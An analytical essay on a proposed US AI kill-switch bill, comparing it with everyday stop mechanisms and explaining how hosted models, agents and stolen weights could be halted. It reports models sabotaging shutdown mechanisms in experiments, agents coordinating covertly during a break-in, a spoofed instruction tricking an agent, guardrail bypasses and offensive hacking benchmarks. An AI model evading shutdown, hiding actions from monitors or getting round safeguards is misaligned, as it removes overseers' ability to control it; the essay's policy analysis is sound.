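A jet ski's kill switch works without anyone deciding to use it. A cord connects the rider's wrist or life jacket to a clip on the engine's cut-off switch. If the rider falls off, the cord pulls the clip out and the engine stops. Some newer craft use a wireless fob that stops the engine when it goes into the water. Without the device, the empty craft could hit a swimmer or leave its rider stranded far from shore.

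Since December 2019, federal law has required manufacturers to fit a cut-off switch to new recreational boats under 26 feet long, except those with very small engines. Since 1 April 2021, drivers of boats under that length have also had to use the link that connects them to the switch, with exceptions for boats steered from an enclosed cabin and older boats that never had a switch. The Coast Guard applies this second rule when a boat is going fast enough to rise and skim over the water. The maximum fine is $100 for a first offense and $500 for a third. Many states had already required jet ski riders to wear the lanyard.

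This division between fitting a switch and using it resembles the bill's division between a company's duty and the government's power. But the law on boats makes the person on board responsible for using the switch, and officials can't use it to stop a jet ski from the shore.

Stopping a jet ski's engine can also be dangerous, because the craft steers by aiming the stream of water that pushes it along. Without that stream, the rider can't steer and the craft slides straight on. A rider who panics in front of a dock and cuts the engine may hit the dock.

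The jet ski lanyard is a more interesting guide to AI than its place in the op-ed suggests. It works automatically when no human is in control, whereas a factory button works only if someone notices the danger and presses it. OpenAI had that kind of trouble in July, when its agents ran for days before an alert led anyone to stop them. A button would not have helped while nobody knew to press it. A similar device for AI agents would halt a run if its human supervisor dropped out or its monitoring failed. The bill would require companies to be able to stop a model, but its list of required abilities does not include stopping one automatically. The Secretary's rule might add that.

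### Trains that stop themselves

Railways have gone furthest in taking the decision to stop away from people. On many trains, the driver must keep hold of a control or respond to regular prompts. If the driver does neither, an alarm sounds and then the brakes come on. Older subway lines also use a mechanical arm beside the track that rises when a signal is red. If a train passes the signal, the arm hits a valve on the train's underside, which applies the brakes.

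High-speed trains need a more elaborate system, because a driver at 300 kilometers an hour cannot reliably read trackside signals and the train needs more than three kilometers to stop. The signaling system sends the permitted speed to a display in the cab, and an onboard computer brakes the train if the driver exceeds it. Japan's high-speed lines also have earthquake sensors. When these detect a dangerous shock, they cut power to the line and the trains brake.

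The US Congress made a version of this compulsory in October 2008. A month earlier, a commuter train in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles had run through a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The engineer had been texting. The new law required positive train control, a system that stops a train before it can hit another train, derail from speeding, enter a work zone or run through a misaligned switch. The requirement applied to main lines that carry passengers or the most dangerous chemicals. The original deadline was the end of 2015, but the railroads didn't finish until the end of 2020.

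This history only partly supports the bill. Congress had known for years that automatic control could prevent such crashes, but it acted only after one had happened. In a release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for acting "before a crisis forces the question", and Chatsworth is a fair example of what he wants to avoid. But positive train control took twelve years to install, even though engineers understood the technology well. It also works because engineers can define a dangerous state exactly, as two trains on one track or a train going faster than the curve allows. No sensor can measure in the same way whether a model is pursuing an unintended goal.

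Stopping a train is usually safe, but it wasn't in Japan's Hokuriku Tunnel in November 1972. Fire broke out in the dining car of a night express, the crew stopped the train inside the tunnel, as the rules required, and 30 people died. Japan's national railway later changed its rules so that a burning train would keep going until it was out of the tunnel. Some European trains now let the driver override a passenger's emergency handle for the same reason. Similarly, whoever orders an AI model shut down needs to know which services depend on it at the time. The draft asks the Secretary to weigh disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rule.

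### The iPhone's lock and erase functions

"Your iPhone has one: if it's stolen, you can erase it remotely," Lieu wrote. The owner signs in from another device and marks the phone as lost, which locks it, and can then erase it. If the phone is offline, the erasure waits until it reconnects. A separate feature, Activation Lock, ties the phone to the owner's Apple account, so a thief who wipes it still can't set it up again. This is the loosest of Lieu's examples, because the phone keeps working throughout and the features protect the owner's property and data from another person, while the bill is meant to keep a machine from harming people other than its owner.

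The iPhone is one of the better examples in support of legislation. Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013, under pressure from prosecutors who wanted to reduce phone robberies. Minnesota passed the first state law requiring such a function in May 2014. California followed in August with a law covering smartphones made from July 2015 onwards. It required a function that could make a stolen phone's essential features unusable, survive a factory reset and be reversed by the owner. The phone had to prompt the owner to turn the function on during set-up, and a company that knowingly sold a phone without it risked a penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone.

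In February 2015, officials who had campaigned for the locks reported that in the twelve months after Apple's change, iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, and smartphone thefts in London fell by half. Those declines could have had other causes, but a comparison from New York is more convincing. In the first five months of 2014, robberies involving Apple products fell by 19% there, while thefts of Samsung products, most of which had no comparable lock, rose by more than 40%.

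All of these falls came before the California and Minnesota laws took effect, so they are evidence that the locks worked, but not much evidence about whether the mandates were necessary. The effect has not held everywhere. Thieves took around 80,000 phones in London in 2024, many for export or parts. The locks also worked by deterring thieves, who could learn beforehand that theft had become less profitable, whereas nobody expects an AI agent to behave better because its developer has an off switch.

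The California law that put the phone lock under private control also restricts the government's use of it, an issue the op-ed doesn't cover. Any official request to cut off service through the lock must comply with an older California statute, which generally requires a court order first, except in emergencies that threaten life.

### When someone else holds the switch

In all four cases, the person or company operating the machine controls the stop, or a mechanism stops the machine automatically. The power grid, also on Lieu's list, is different and is the closest match to what the bill would let Homeland Security do.

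A power grid has to keep supply and demand constantly in balance. When supply falls short, relays or operators disconnect some customers to save the system for the rest. During extreme cold in February 2021, the operator of the Texas grid ordered utilities to cut off so much demand that more than 4.5 million people lost power. The order probably prevented a collapse that could have lasted weeks. More than 200 people died, and federal investigators linked most of the deaths to the outages. A central authority had ordered private companies to cut a service, in steps, for everyone's benefit, and people who had done nothing wrong were harmed. The example supports a shutdown power, but it also shows why such a power needs careful rules about who loses service and for how long.

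Cars are an awkward counterexample. A 2021 federal infrastructure law required the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to write a standard for technology that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits the use of the car. Many Republicans call this a "kill switch", although the law gives no official a way to turn off a car remotely. *House GOP Address Potential 'Kill-Switch' Tech on New Cars* (Quesada, 2026) quotes one opponent who called it "Big Brother technology" and had introduced an amendment to remove it. Thomas Massie of Kentucky had tried to repeal the requirement in January but failed when 57 Republicans opposed him, a count reported in Fox News' *'YOU'RE HOSED': Government 'kill switch' could stop you from driving*. In that piece, the contributor Kennedy warns that the technology lacks due process and that a government could use it against its political enemies.

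Fox News also ran Lieu's op-ed, which describes kill switches as an ordinary part of life. The two pieces conflict less than they appear to, because people seem to accept a switch when they hold it themselves or when it protects them at work, and to resist one that might stop them against their will. The premise that society expects kill switches on powerful machines is therefore true mainly of switches that users and operators control. Lieu's list makes a developer's duty to keep a switch look normal, but it does little to support a federal power to order its use.

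ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues directly for the government's role, without comparisons to household devices. The group imagines a regulator that learns of an imminent emergency and must "pull the plug" on several companies at once. It also points out that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people. Whether or not the scenario is plausible, it gives a reason to put a switch outside the company, which the jet ski comparison does not.

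### Recalls of food, toys and cars

Lieu addresses this gap in the op-ed by turning from switches to recalls. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) orders contaminated food off the shelves, the Consumer Product Safety Commission pulls dangerous toys from the market, and NHTSA orders recalls of defective cars. These are government powers over private products, so they are the right kind of precedent.

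These powers are also slower and gentler than his summary implies. Companies carry out most recalls themselves, often after an agency has pressed them. The FDA gained a general power to order food recalls only in 2011. Before using it, the agency must find a reasonable probability that the food will cause serious harm or death and give the company a chance to act voluntarily. It must also offer a hearing within two days of an order. It issued its first such order in 2018, against a maker of herbal products contaminated with salmonella. The Consumer Product Safety Commission must normally offer a hearing before forcing a recall, though it can ask a court to step in when a hazard is imminent. NHTSA must first investigate and hear the manufacturer's side.

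The draft bill would let the Secretary act faster than any of them. The Secretary wouldn't have to ask the company first, and the bill replaces a hearing with a petition that the Secretary can defeat by not responding for five days. An emergency involving software may well justify that speed, but the justification has to come from the nature of the emergency rather than from the law on toys.

Drivers who get a recall letter can also keep driving, and many never take the car in for repair, whereas a company that hosts its own model can withdraw it from every customer at once. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run, are the AI systems most like a car or a toy, because the product has left the maker's hands. In a CNBC interview reposted by his office, Lieu said that the bill as written would not affect them. "People just take them," he said, and a company can't fix a copy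 it no longer controls.

Two federal powers that Lieu doesn't mention would support his case better. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order everybody out of the affected part of the mine at once, without going to court, and the order stands until the danger has passed. On 13 March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order. Airlines and their passengers bore much of the disruption. The FAA lifted the order in November 2020, after Boeing changed the aircraft and the agency approved the changes.

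In both cases, an official has the authority to stop a dangerous operation immediately, which is what the sponsors want. Both also depend on the agency's decades of expertise and on some idea of what would end the stop. The draft bill includes no conditions for ending one.

### Crash tests

In the same interview, Lieu compared the bill to the crash testing of cars to argue that it would not hold back innovation. "We don't slow down how they build their models," he said. If a finished model turns out to have a catastrophic flaw, the company or the government must be able to shut it down.

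He describes something closer to a recall than to a crash test. Crash testing shows how a car behaves in a collision before anyone is killed in it. American manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards before selling them, and the government buys some cars and crashes them to check. The AI Kill Switch Act would not require a company to test a model before releasing it. Lieu is drafting a separate testing bill, which would correspond to crash tests.

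The comparison could still support a requirement to test kill switches. A carmaker has to show that its brakes work, and a developer could likewise have to show that its kill switch works by shutting down a model in a drill. Without such evidence, a duty to keep a switch gives little assurance between emergencies that the switch will work. The Secretary's rule would determine whether any company has to run these drills.

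### Brakes and the claim about innovation

"Brakes are the reason cars go fast," Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said in the July release, and Lieu said nearly the same thing in August. Brad Carson described humans with both hands on the wheel "and a foot ready at the brake". All three present control as a help to progress. Politico reported that Moran also suggested the bill would promote innovation.

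Beall, whose claim is the most specific, predicts that companies with this kind of control over their agents will release products sooner, sell into "higher-stakes markets" and take business from rivals that lack it. This is plausible, and a product already on sale gives it some support. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft division has developed what it calls the Agent Kill Switch. An operator can use it to halt a request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs for its work. Salesforce presumably expects businesses to trust agents more if they can stop them.

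But the stronger Beall's argument is, the less clear it is that Congress has to act. If customers reward a working switch, companies will build one without a law, as MuleSoft did. The sponsors need to explain why the market would fall short, and the history of brakes provides one reason.

In the 1870s, American railroads began fitting passenger trains with George Westinghouse's air brake, which let the engineer brake every car from the locomotive. Most freight trains got air brakes much later. Until then, brakemen ran along the roofs of moving cars to turn a handwheel on each one, and many fell to their deaths. Railroads constantly exchanged freight cars, so a company that paid for good brakes benefited less when its cars were coupled to others that had none. In 1893 Congress required air brakes and automatic couplers on trains in interstate commerce. Freight trains then grew longer, heavier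 and faster. This history supports Beall's argument for at least one technology, though one that Congress had mandated.

AI companies face a different obstacle because the people at risk from a runaway model may not be their customers. Hugging Face was not a customer for OpenAI's test when the agents broke in, so no competitor could have won its business by offering a safer test. A company that considers only its customers will probably spend too little on protecting everybody else, which is a respectable reason for a legal duty.

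None of this applies to the government's power. A car's brakes give the driver confidence because the driver controls them. The second brake pedal in a driving instructor's car is sensible, but nobody claims that it lets the learner go faster. A business deciding whether to build its products on a frontier model would have to allow for the chance that a federal order would take the model away, possibly for reasons unrelated to the business and with no date for its return. It might keep a second supplier ready, which is prudent but costs money. But a clear statutory power might worry customers less than June's improvised order did, because they could read the conditions in advance.

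Lieu said in the CNBC interview that the bill would not slow the building of models, which is a more modest claim than Beall's and easier to defend. The duty to keep a kill switch probably would not slow that work, because it applies only to large businesses and the biggest developers can already stop their own models.

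## What turning off an AI model involves

Developers can stop their own models because the models run on computers that the developers own or rent. A model's weights are files that do nothing by themselves. To put a model into service, a company loads copies of the weights onto many groups of specialized chips, usually in more than one data center. When somebody types a question, the service's software checks the account and sends the request to a group of chips with spare capacity, which produces the answer a few characters at a time. Two people using the same model at the same time are probably using different copies.

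There is therefore no single machine to unplug. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explained that the "switch" would mean disabling or throttling several technical processes. For a model served from data centers, "off" means no computer is using the model's weights to answer requests. The weight files normally survive, so the company can load them again.

### Closing a model that millions of people use

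Suppose a company discovers that its newest model has been hiding some of its actions from the monitoring software. Forty million people use the model through a chat app. Several thousand businesses have built it into their own products, and some of them run agents on it. The abilities listed in the draft bill give the company several possible responses, and it might start with the narrowest and work up to the widest.

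The company could begin by suspending one account or blocking one pattern of use. Staff cancel the customer's access key, or set the software that screens incoming requests to refuse a certain kind. Everyone else can still use the model. The customer's own software also keeps running, and if that software is an agent, it still has whatever passwords the customer gave it. A suspension works well when one customer is the problem, but here the fault is in the model, so every other customer is using a faulty model too.

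Ending user access goes further. The entrance software refuses all outside requests, and forty million people see an error message. But the model is still loaded on the chips, and the company's employees and internal agents can still use it. That helps the people investigating the fault, but it means that ending user access won't stop internal agents that are misbehaving.

To deal with those, the company has to stop inference, so that the chips produce no output for any user. Answers break off mid-sentence. However, the company cannot recall anything the model has already sent out. If the model had just instructed an agent's program to pay an invoice, the program may still pay it.

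The company might prefer to switch back to an earlier model, which would keep the app working, though less well. It would need enough chips to run the older model and time to load it. The older model may have the same fault, since companies often train successive models in similar ways. An agent halfway through a job could also resume it, because the agent's program keeps a record of the work so far and can pass that record to the replacement model. Most customers would want this, unless the job was dangerous.

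The last item on the bill's list is to "shut down" the model, a term the draft does not define. A sensible reading is that the company removes the weights from every machine that serves them and lets nobody reload them without approval. Cutting the electricity would be quicker but cruder, and Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, warns in *The Law of Stop* that it can corrupt the logs that investigators need. He credits the AI Kill Switch Act as the only American proposal to require companies to preserve weights and telemetry after a stop, but notes that it does not specify the order in which a company should take the steps.

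Much of this is routine. Developers limit how fast customers can send requests, ban accounts and retire old models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and restored the previous version. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which provides for rolling a model back, discontinuing it and, as a last resort, removing it from the market. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty methods of governing AI models in use and found that fifteen rest on technology that major commercial providers already run. The rating covers whether the technology exists, and Ansari cautions that the technology may not hold up against someone determined to defeat it.

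The bill's requirement would therefore usually be easy to meet. It might still change something, because a company that is able to stop a model may not have decided when it would do so. Perez found that the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover when the companies would delay developing or releasing a model, but don't cover halting one that is already running.

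### Models inside the company and on other companies' computers

To turn off a model that only employees use, a company must find every internal job that runs on it, since there is no public service to shut down. The people who would have to stop those jobs may need them for their own work. OpenAI faced a similar problem in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the highest risk level for hacking in its safety framework. According to Perez, the company paused the internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments with limited access to networks and tools. Development continued, so the stop was partial. That was probably reasonable, but outsiders could not see how complete the stop was.

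The draft bill is poorly suited to purely internal models because it requires that a company offer its technology to others. The developer of an internal model might still be covered if it also sells another large model. Whether its duties would then extend to the internal model depends on how the Secretary reads the phrase "a covered technology of such covered entity".

Many models also run on computers their developers don't own. Anthropic, for instance, sells access to its models directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Closing its own service would not close the others, so a complete stop needs the cloud companies to act as well. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers that use large amounts of cloud computing have a direct line to the cloud operator, who can physically shut down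 the hardware at the developer's request.

The draft does not include that precaution. A big cloud company that resells a model might count as a covered entity, in which case the Secretary could order it to stop too, but a smaller host would not qualify. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have extended the duty to some operators of computing clusters.

Voluntary cooperation may be enough in most emergencies, but it has limits. After the Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus firms, domain registries and service providers formed a voluntary group to contain it. Perez quotes a participant who recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

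### Agents whose actions outlast the session

Agents are harder to stop than chatbots because an agent has two parts. The model only produces text, including requests for action. A separate program carries out those requests, using accounts and passwords its owner supplied. The two parts often run on different companies' servers. Perez lists six places where somebody could intervene: the model, the program's connections to tools and services, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply.

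No single intervention stops everything. If the developer stops the model, the program keeps running and its latest requests may still go through, and if the customer shuts down the program, the model is still available to everyone else. Perez notes that the bill's four measures do not cover the servers, chips or power supply. In the July attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a shared store of software components. Closing that channel, which was not on Perez's list, would have been another way to disrupt them.

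None of the six interventions would unsend an email or reverse a payment. Perez proposes limiting what an agent can make final. A bank could hold certain transfers before settling them, and a storage service could keep deleted files recoverable for a while. He would use such delays only for actions dangerous enough to justify them. The bill has no such provision, and it is hard to see how a rule about stopping models could include one.

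### Stolen weights and open-weight models

If someone steals a model's weights, the people who want it stopped no longer control all the computers it can run on. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An order to the developer would shut down the developer's copies but not the thief's.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate controls at data centers as technically ready. But even they, who want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI, concede that once powerful weights reach malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes "very challenging". Making a model run only on particular hardware could make a stolen copy hard to use, but they rate that as lacking even a working prototype. A thief would still need expensive chips to run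 a frontier model at any scale. Authorities might find those chips or persuade a cloud company to stop renting them out, though that would be more like a police investigation than switching off a model.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its files and can't fix the copies people download. That is why Lieu called these models "a difficult problem" in an August CNBC interview, which his office reposted, though he did not rule out including them in an "alert system" later.

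His reason is sound, but his statement that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models is a little too broad. The draft never mentions them as a class. A large enough company that hosts one for paying customers could meet the definition of a covered entity, and the Secretary could then order that company to stop serving it. Such an order might matter because many people would rather rent a large model than buy the chips to run it, though every downloaded copy would keep working. Ansari similarly concludes that retraining can remove the controls inside a model, but controls on the platform that hosts it can survive.

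With the exemption, the bill would give the government the most control over models that their developers can already stop. This is a serious gap if open-weight models come close to the frontier. In its report on the interview, CNBC described Chinese open-weight models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, as quickly catching up with American ones.

### Foreign models and the British refusal

The draft's definitions do not exclude foreign companies. If a Chinese developer sold a large enough hosted service, the Secretary could order it to stop, but the order would be harder to enforce. The government might block the service inside the United States, but the model would keep running for everyone else, including anyone using it to attack American targets.

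Britain has this problem with nearly every leading model. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a British kill switch as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would let ministers use "last-resort powers" to shut down data centers, or the AI systems in them, in a security or operational emergency. Computer Weekly reported that ControlAI, which also backs the American bill, supported him. In early September, members of the House of Lords called for similar powers. In *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Kelly (2026) linked their call to a second worry, that British firms rely too heavily on foreign technology.

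The UK government rejected the call for a kill switch on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same system stayed available abroad or somebody developed it there, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The refusal was consistent with the government's general approach. At an earlier stage of the same bill, a minister had opposed singling out AI in the bill's rules on incident reports and said the government was dealing with AI risks "primarily at the point of use", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*.

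Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, found the decision understandable, arguing that one country's switch would be largely ineffective without support from the model providers and the wider infrastructure (*Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*, in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, 2026). In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a commercial reason, telling the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

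The British argument is a strong case against blocking access to a foreign service, but a weaker one against Sobel's proposal, because a system that runs in a British data center does stop if the data center shuts down. The European Union has also taken a different view of its own leverage. Its AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

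The argument has much less force in Washington. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, so an order to them from Homeland Security could stop their models worldwide. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) observes that a frontier model sold through a commercial interface "can be withdrawn by administrative order at any time", and that some states treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against American pressure. Those models appeal to them because nobody in Washington can turn them off. If foreign customers feared an American shutdown power, some might therefore move to models that no one can stop.

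### Could attackers use the switch?

The Washington Examiner op-ed *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (29 July 2026) opens with an imagined AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out its controllers. It dismisses the sponsors' fears as science fiction, and its headline makes the bolder claim that the switch would cause the disaster.

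Most obviously, that could happen if the wrong person used the switch, and Perez gives two cases that make the danger credible. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the plant's emergency shutdown controllers. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. In a more recent test of AI agents, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent to stop. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

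Some of this danger exists without the bill, because developers already have controls that an intruder could misuse. Under the bill, the Secretary would send an order for the company's staff to carry out, rather than shutting down servers directly. A forger would therefore have to deceive people who can call the department to check. But the draft does not require a company to authenticate orders or protect its shutdown controls from intruders. CISA could cover both in its voluntary standards.

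The possibility that an AI could change its own passwords is a reason to keep some control out of its reach, such as the cloud operator's direct line or the data center's power supply. This would be a better switch than the draft requires.

DW raised the concern that models might one day become sophisticated enough to bypass a kill switch. Perez describes the largest experiment on the subject, in which researchers ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. That rate is alarming, but the models had access to the mechanism. A test built on realistic, harmless situations produced a rate of about 16%. Perez also analyzed 1,213 real incidents and counted only two in which a system resisted being stopped: a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer,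 and the chatbot Grok, which resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it. Telling a model to accept shutdown is evidently not enough. Canceling an agent's passwords works regardless of what the model writes, as long as the agent can't restore them.

### Hospitals, power grids and speed

A shutdown can hurt people who depend on the model. When OpenAI removed an older model from ChatGPT in August 2025, enough users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. The harm could be more serious for a hospital that used a model to sort emergency patients, or a utility that used one to balance its grid, because they might need the model at the moment it was shut off.

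The draft's instruction to weigh disruption to critical infrastructure applies only to writing the rule. The section on emergency orders contains nothing about the damage an order might cause. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to consider such disruption when carrying out a shutdown.

The bill's defenders can fairly reply that AI services already fail sometimes, and that a hospital that could not survive an order could not survive an ordinary outage either. But most outages end within hours, while an order under the draft has no end date. Perez argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to provide a minimum service without AI, enough to triage patients, authorize payments or maintain water supplies. He found no existing law that imposes this duty. It seems right to place it on these institutions, because they know what their patients and customers need, but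 somebody would have to pay for the backup.

The opposite worry is that a stop would come too late. An agent with access to a brokerage account can sell everything in it before the owner has read the first confirmation. The Secretary's order would be the slowest remedy, because it has to wait for an incident and then a formal determination. Only an automatic stop is fast enough for anything that happens in seconds. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor caught about 95% of an agent's violations, on average between three and four steps before they happened. Such results may not carry over to a busy commercial service, where even rare false alarms would interrupt many customers. Some emergencies, like the attack on Hugging Face, last long enough for a human to step in.

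### Is it political theater?

The October article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted gave two grounds for critics' charge of political theater, that some proposals face significant technical challenges and that some leave questions of liability unresolved. The draft is open to both criticisms. It doesn't cover downloaded models, and it doesn't say who bears the loss when a company breaks its contracts with customers by obeying an order, or when the order turns out to have been a mistake.

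Perez's incident study offers the bill limited support here. In about 80% of the incidents he analyzed, nothing stopped the system. He looked separately at 35 cases in which a highly autonomous system could have had a stop but did not. In 30 of them, it lacked the technical means, which the bill would require companies to maintain. But 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about frontier models in data centers.

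The bill would require incident reports, preserve evidence and have officials verify that a stop had happened, so calling it "theater" is too harsh. The word more fairly describes the promise that someone could switch off any AI that went rogue.

### What carries over from everyday machines

The factory emergency stop is the most useful comparison. Its controlled halt and separate restart step would both suit a hosted model, but the draft lacks the restart step. The jet ski lanyard has a counterpart in proposals for AI chips that would work only while somebody kept renewing their authorization. Railways show why coordination matters, since a controller who stops one train has to think about the trains behind it.

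The comparison to the iPhone's lock applies only to hosted models. A stolen iPhone has to connect to Apple's servers before it can be reactivated, but a downloaded model can run without anyone's approval.

The main thing AI lacks is a control like a factory's red button, which is next to the person who sees the danger and ends the danger when pressed. In July, Hugging Face saw the danger, but the controls were at OpenAI.

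## The hacking abilities of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The break-in at Hugging Face was one of two incidents that the sponsors cited in July. The other involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu wrote, "had cyber hacking capabilities so advanced" that the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut them down. That description of their abilities is largely right for Mythos 5 but misleading for Fable 5, which had the same underlying ability but also had guardrails that usually kept customers from using it. The office's explanation of why the government acted also omits a report, released just before the order, that researchers had found a way past those guardrails.

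### One model, two versions

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with a technical report, the *System Card* (2026). The two have the same weights, and the *System Card* describes them as two configurations of one model. Anthropic lifted the guardrails against hacking from Mythos 5 and offered it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend important software. Fable 5 kept the guardrails and was available to anyone.

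The main guardrail against hacking is a pair of filters. The first monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation. When it flags something, a second AI model helps decide whether to block the request. In most of Anthropic's products, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests instead. The filters are strict by design, so they also stop some legitimate work, such as a programmer checking their own company's code for security flaws.

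The filters intervened so consistently in Anthropic's hacking tests that the company judged Fable 5's hacking ability to be about the same as Opus 4.8's and published no separate scores for it. In one test, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, though on average only after 27 steps.

Both versions followed Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. Anthropic limited that model to about 40 organizations because it considered the model's offensive abilities too dangerous for a wider release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One of Axios's sources said the National Security Agency was among them. Mythos 5 then replaced Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing. The public release of Fable 5 therefore gave ordinary customers their first access to a model of this class, with only guardrails to keep them from using its hacking skills.

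### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Many vulnerabilities never lead to an exploit, because going from crashing a program to controlling it takes a lot of skill. Anthropic reported four tests of hacking abilities, all with the guardrails off.

- **CyberGym** gives a model a general description of a known flaw in an open-source project and asks it to trigger that flaw. The model gets one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks.
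- **OSS-Fuzz**, Anthropic's own test, gives no clues about the flaw. The model has to find one in up-to-date software and take it as far toward an exploit as it can. The test has about 830 starting points in 228 projects.
- **ExploitBench** uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It awards credit for 16 steps between reaching the flaw and running code of the attacker's choice.
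- **Firefox 147** starts from crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in that version of the browser. The model must build an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere.

| Test and measure | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: flaws triggered | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% | not reported |
| OSS-Fuzz: a memory crash or better | 80.0% | 76.7% | 61.5% | not reported |
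| OSS-Fuzz: ability to write to memory, or better | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% | not reported |
| ExploitBench: steps completed | 78% | 69% | 40% | 34% |
| Firefox 147: working exploits | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% | not reported |

Mythos 5 was only slightly better than Opus 4.8 at triggering a known flaw, but ten times as likely to produce a working exploit for Firefox. Opus 4.8 often got partway to an exploit but didn't finish it. So Mythos 5's advantage over an ordinary frontier model was much larger in building attacks than in finding weak points.

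Most of the jump in scores came with Mythos Preview in April. Mythos 5 scored considerably higher than Preview on the Firefox test but only modestly higher on the others.

These results are impressive, but they don't mean that Mythos 5 could break into 88% of browsers, because the Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox and other defenses that a real attacker would have to defeat. In OSS-Fuzz, where the model got no hints, it earned the top grade on only 13 targets, one more than Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran all these tests itself. For ExploitBench, it used the benchmark's standard software for every model, and GPT-5.5 might have done better with tools built for it.

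### Attacks on whole networks

The UK's AISI tested whether the models could carry out a long attack from start to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

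AISI then tested early versions of Mythos 5 and sent Anthropic its conclusions for the system card. Mythos 5 took over the same network in six of ten attempts. AISI described this as matching Mythos Preview, so it had evidently retested the older model since April and got better results. Mythos 5 failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which Mythos Preview had done in three of ten attempts. No model completed the attack on a newer company network with basic defenses such as antivirus software, though Mythos 5 regularly reached step 21 of 23.

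AISI concluded that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The simulated networks had no staff responding to alarms, and the agent received a starting point and an objective, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against a well-defended bank.

The comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is closer here than on ExploitBench. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, pointed out in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview. With ten attempts each, that difference could easily be chance. But he used the April figure for Mythos Preview, and the later one is twice as high. AISI also told Anthropic that Mythos 5 was ahead of GPT-5.5 on its expert-level tasks.

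At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, said that Mythos had got into nearly all of the government's classified systems, "not in weeks but in hours". He cited General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA, as his source. An anonymous official gave the Associated Press a weaker account (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official confirmed that the model had identified vulnerabilities within hours during a joint test with intelligence agencies, but said this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time.

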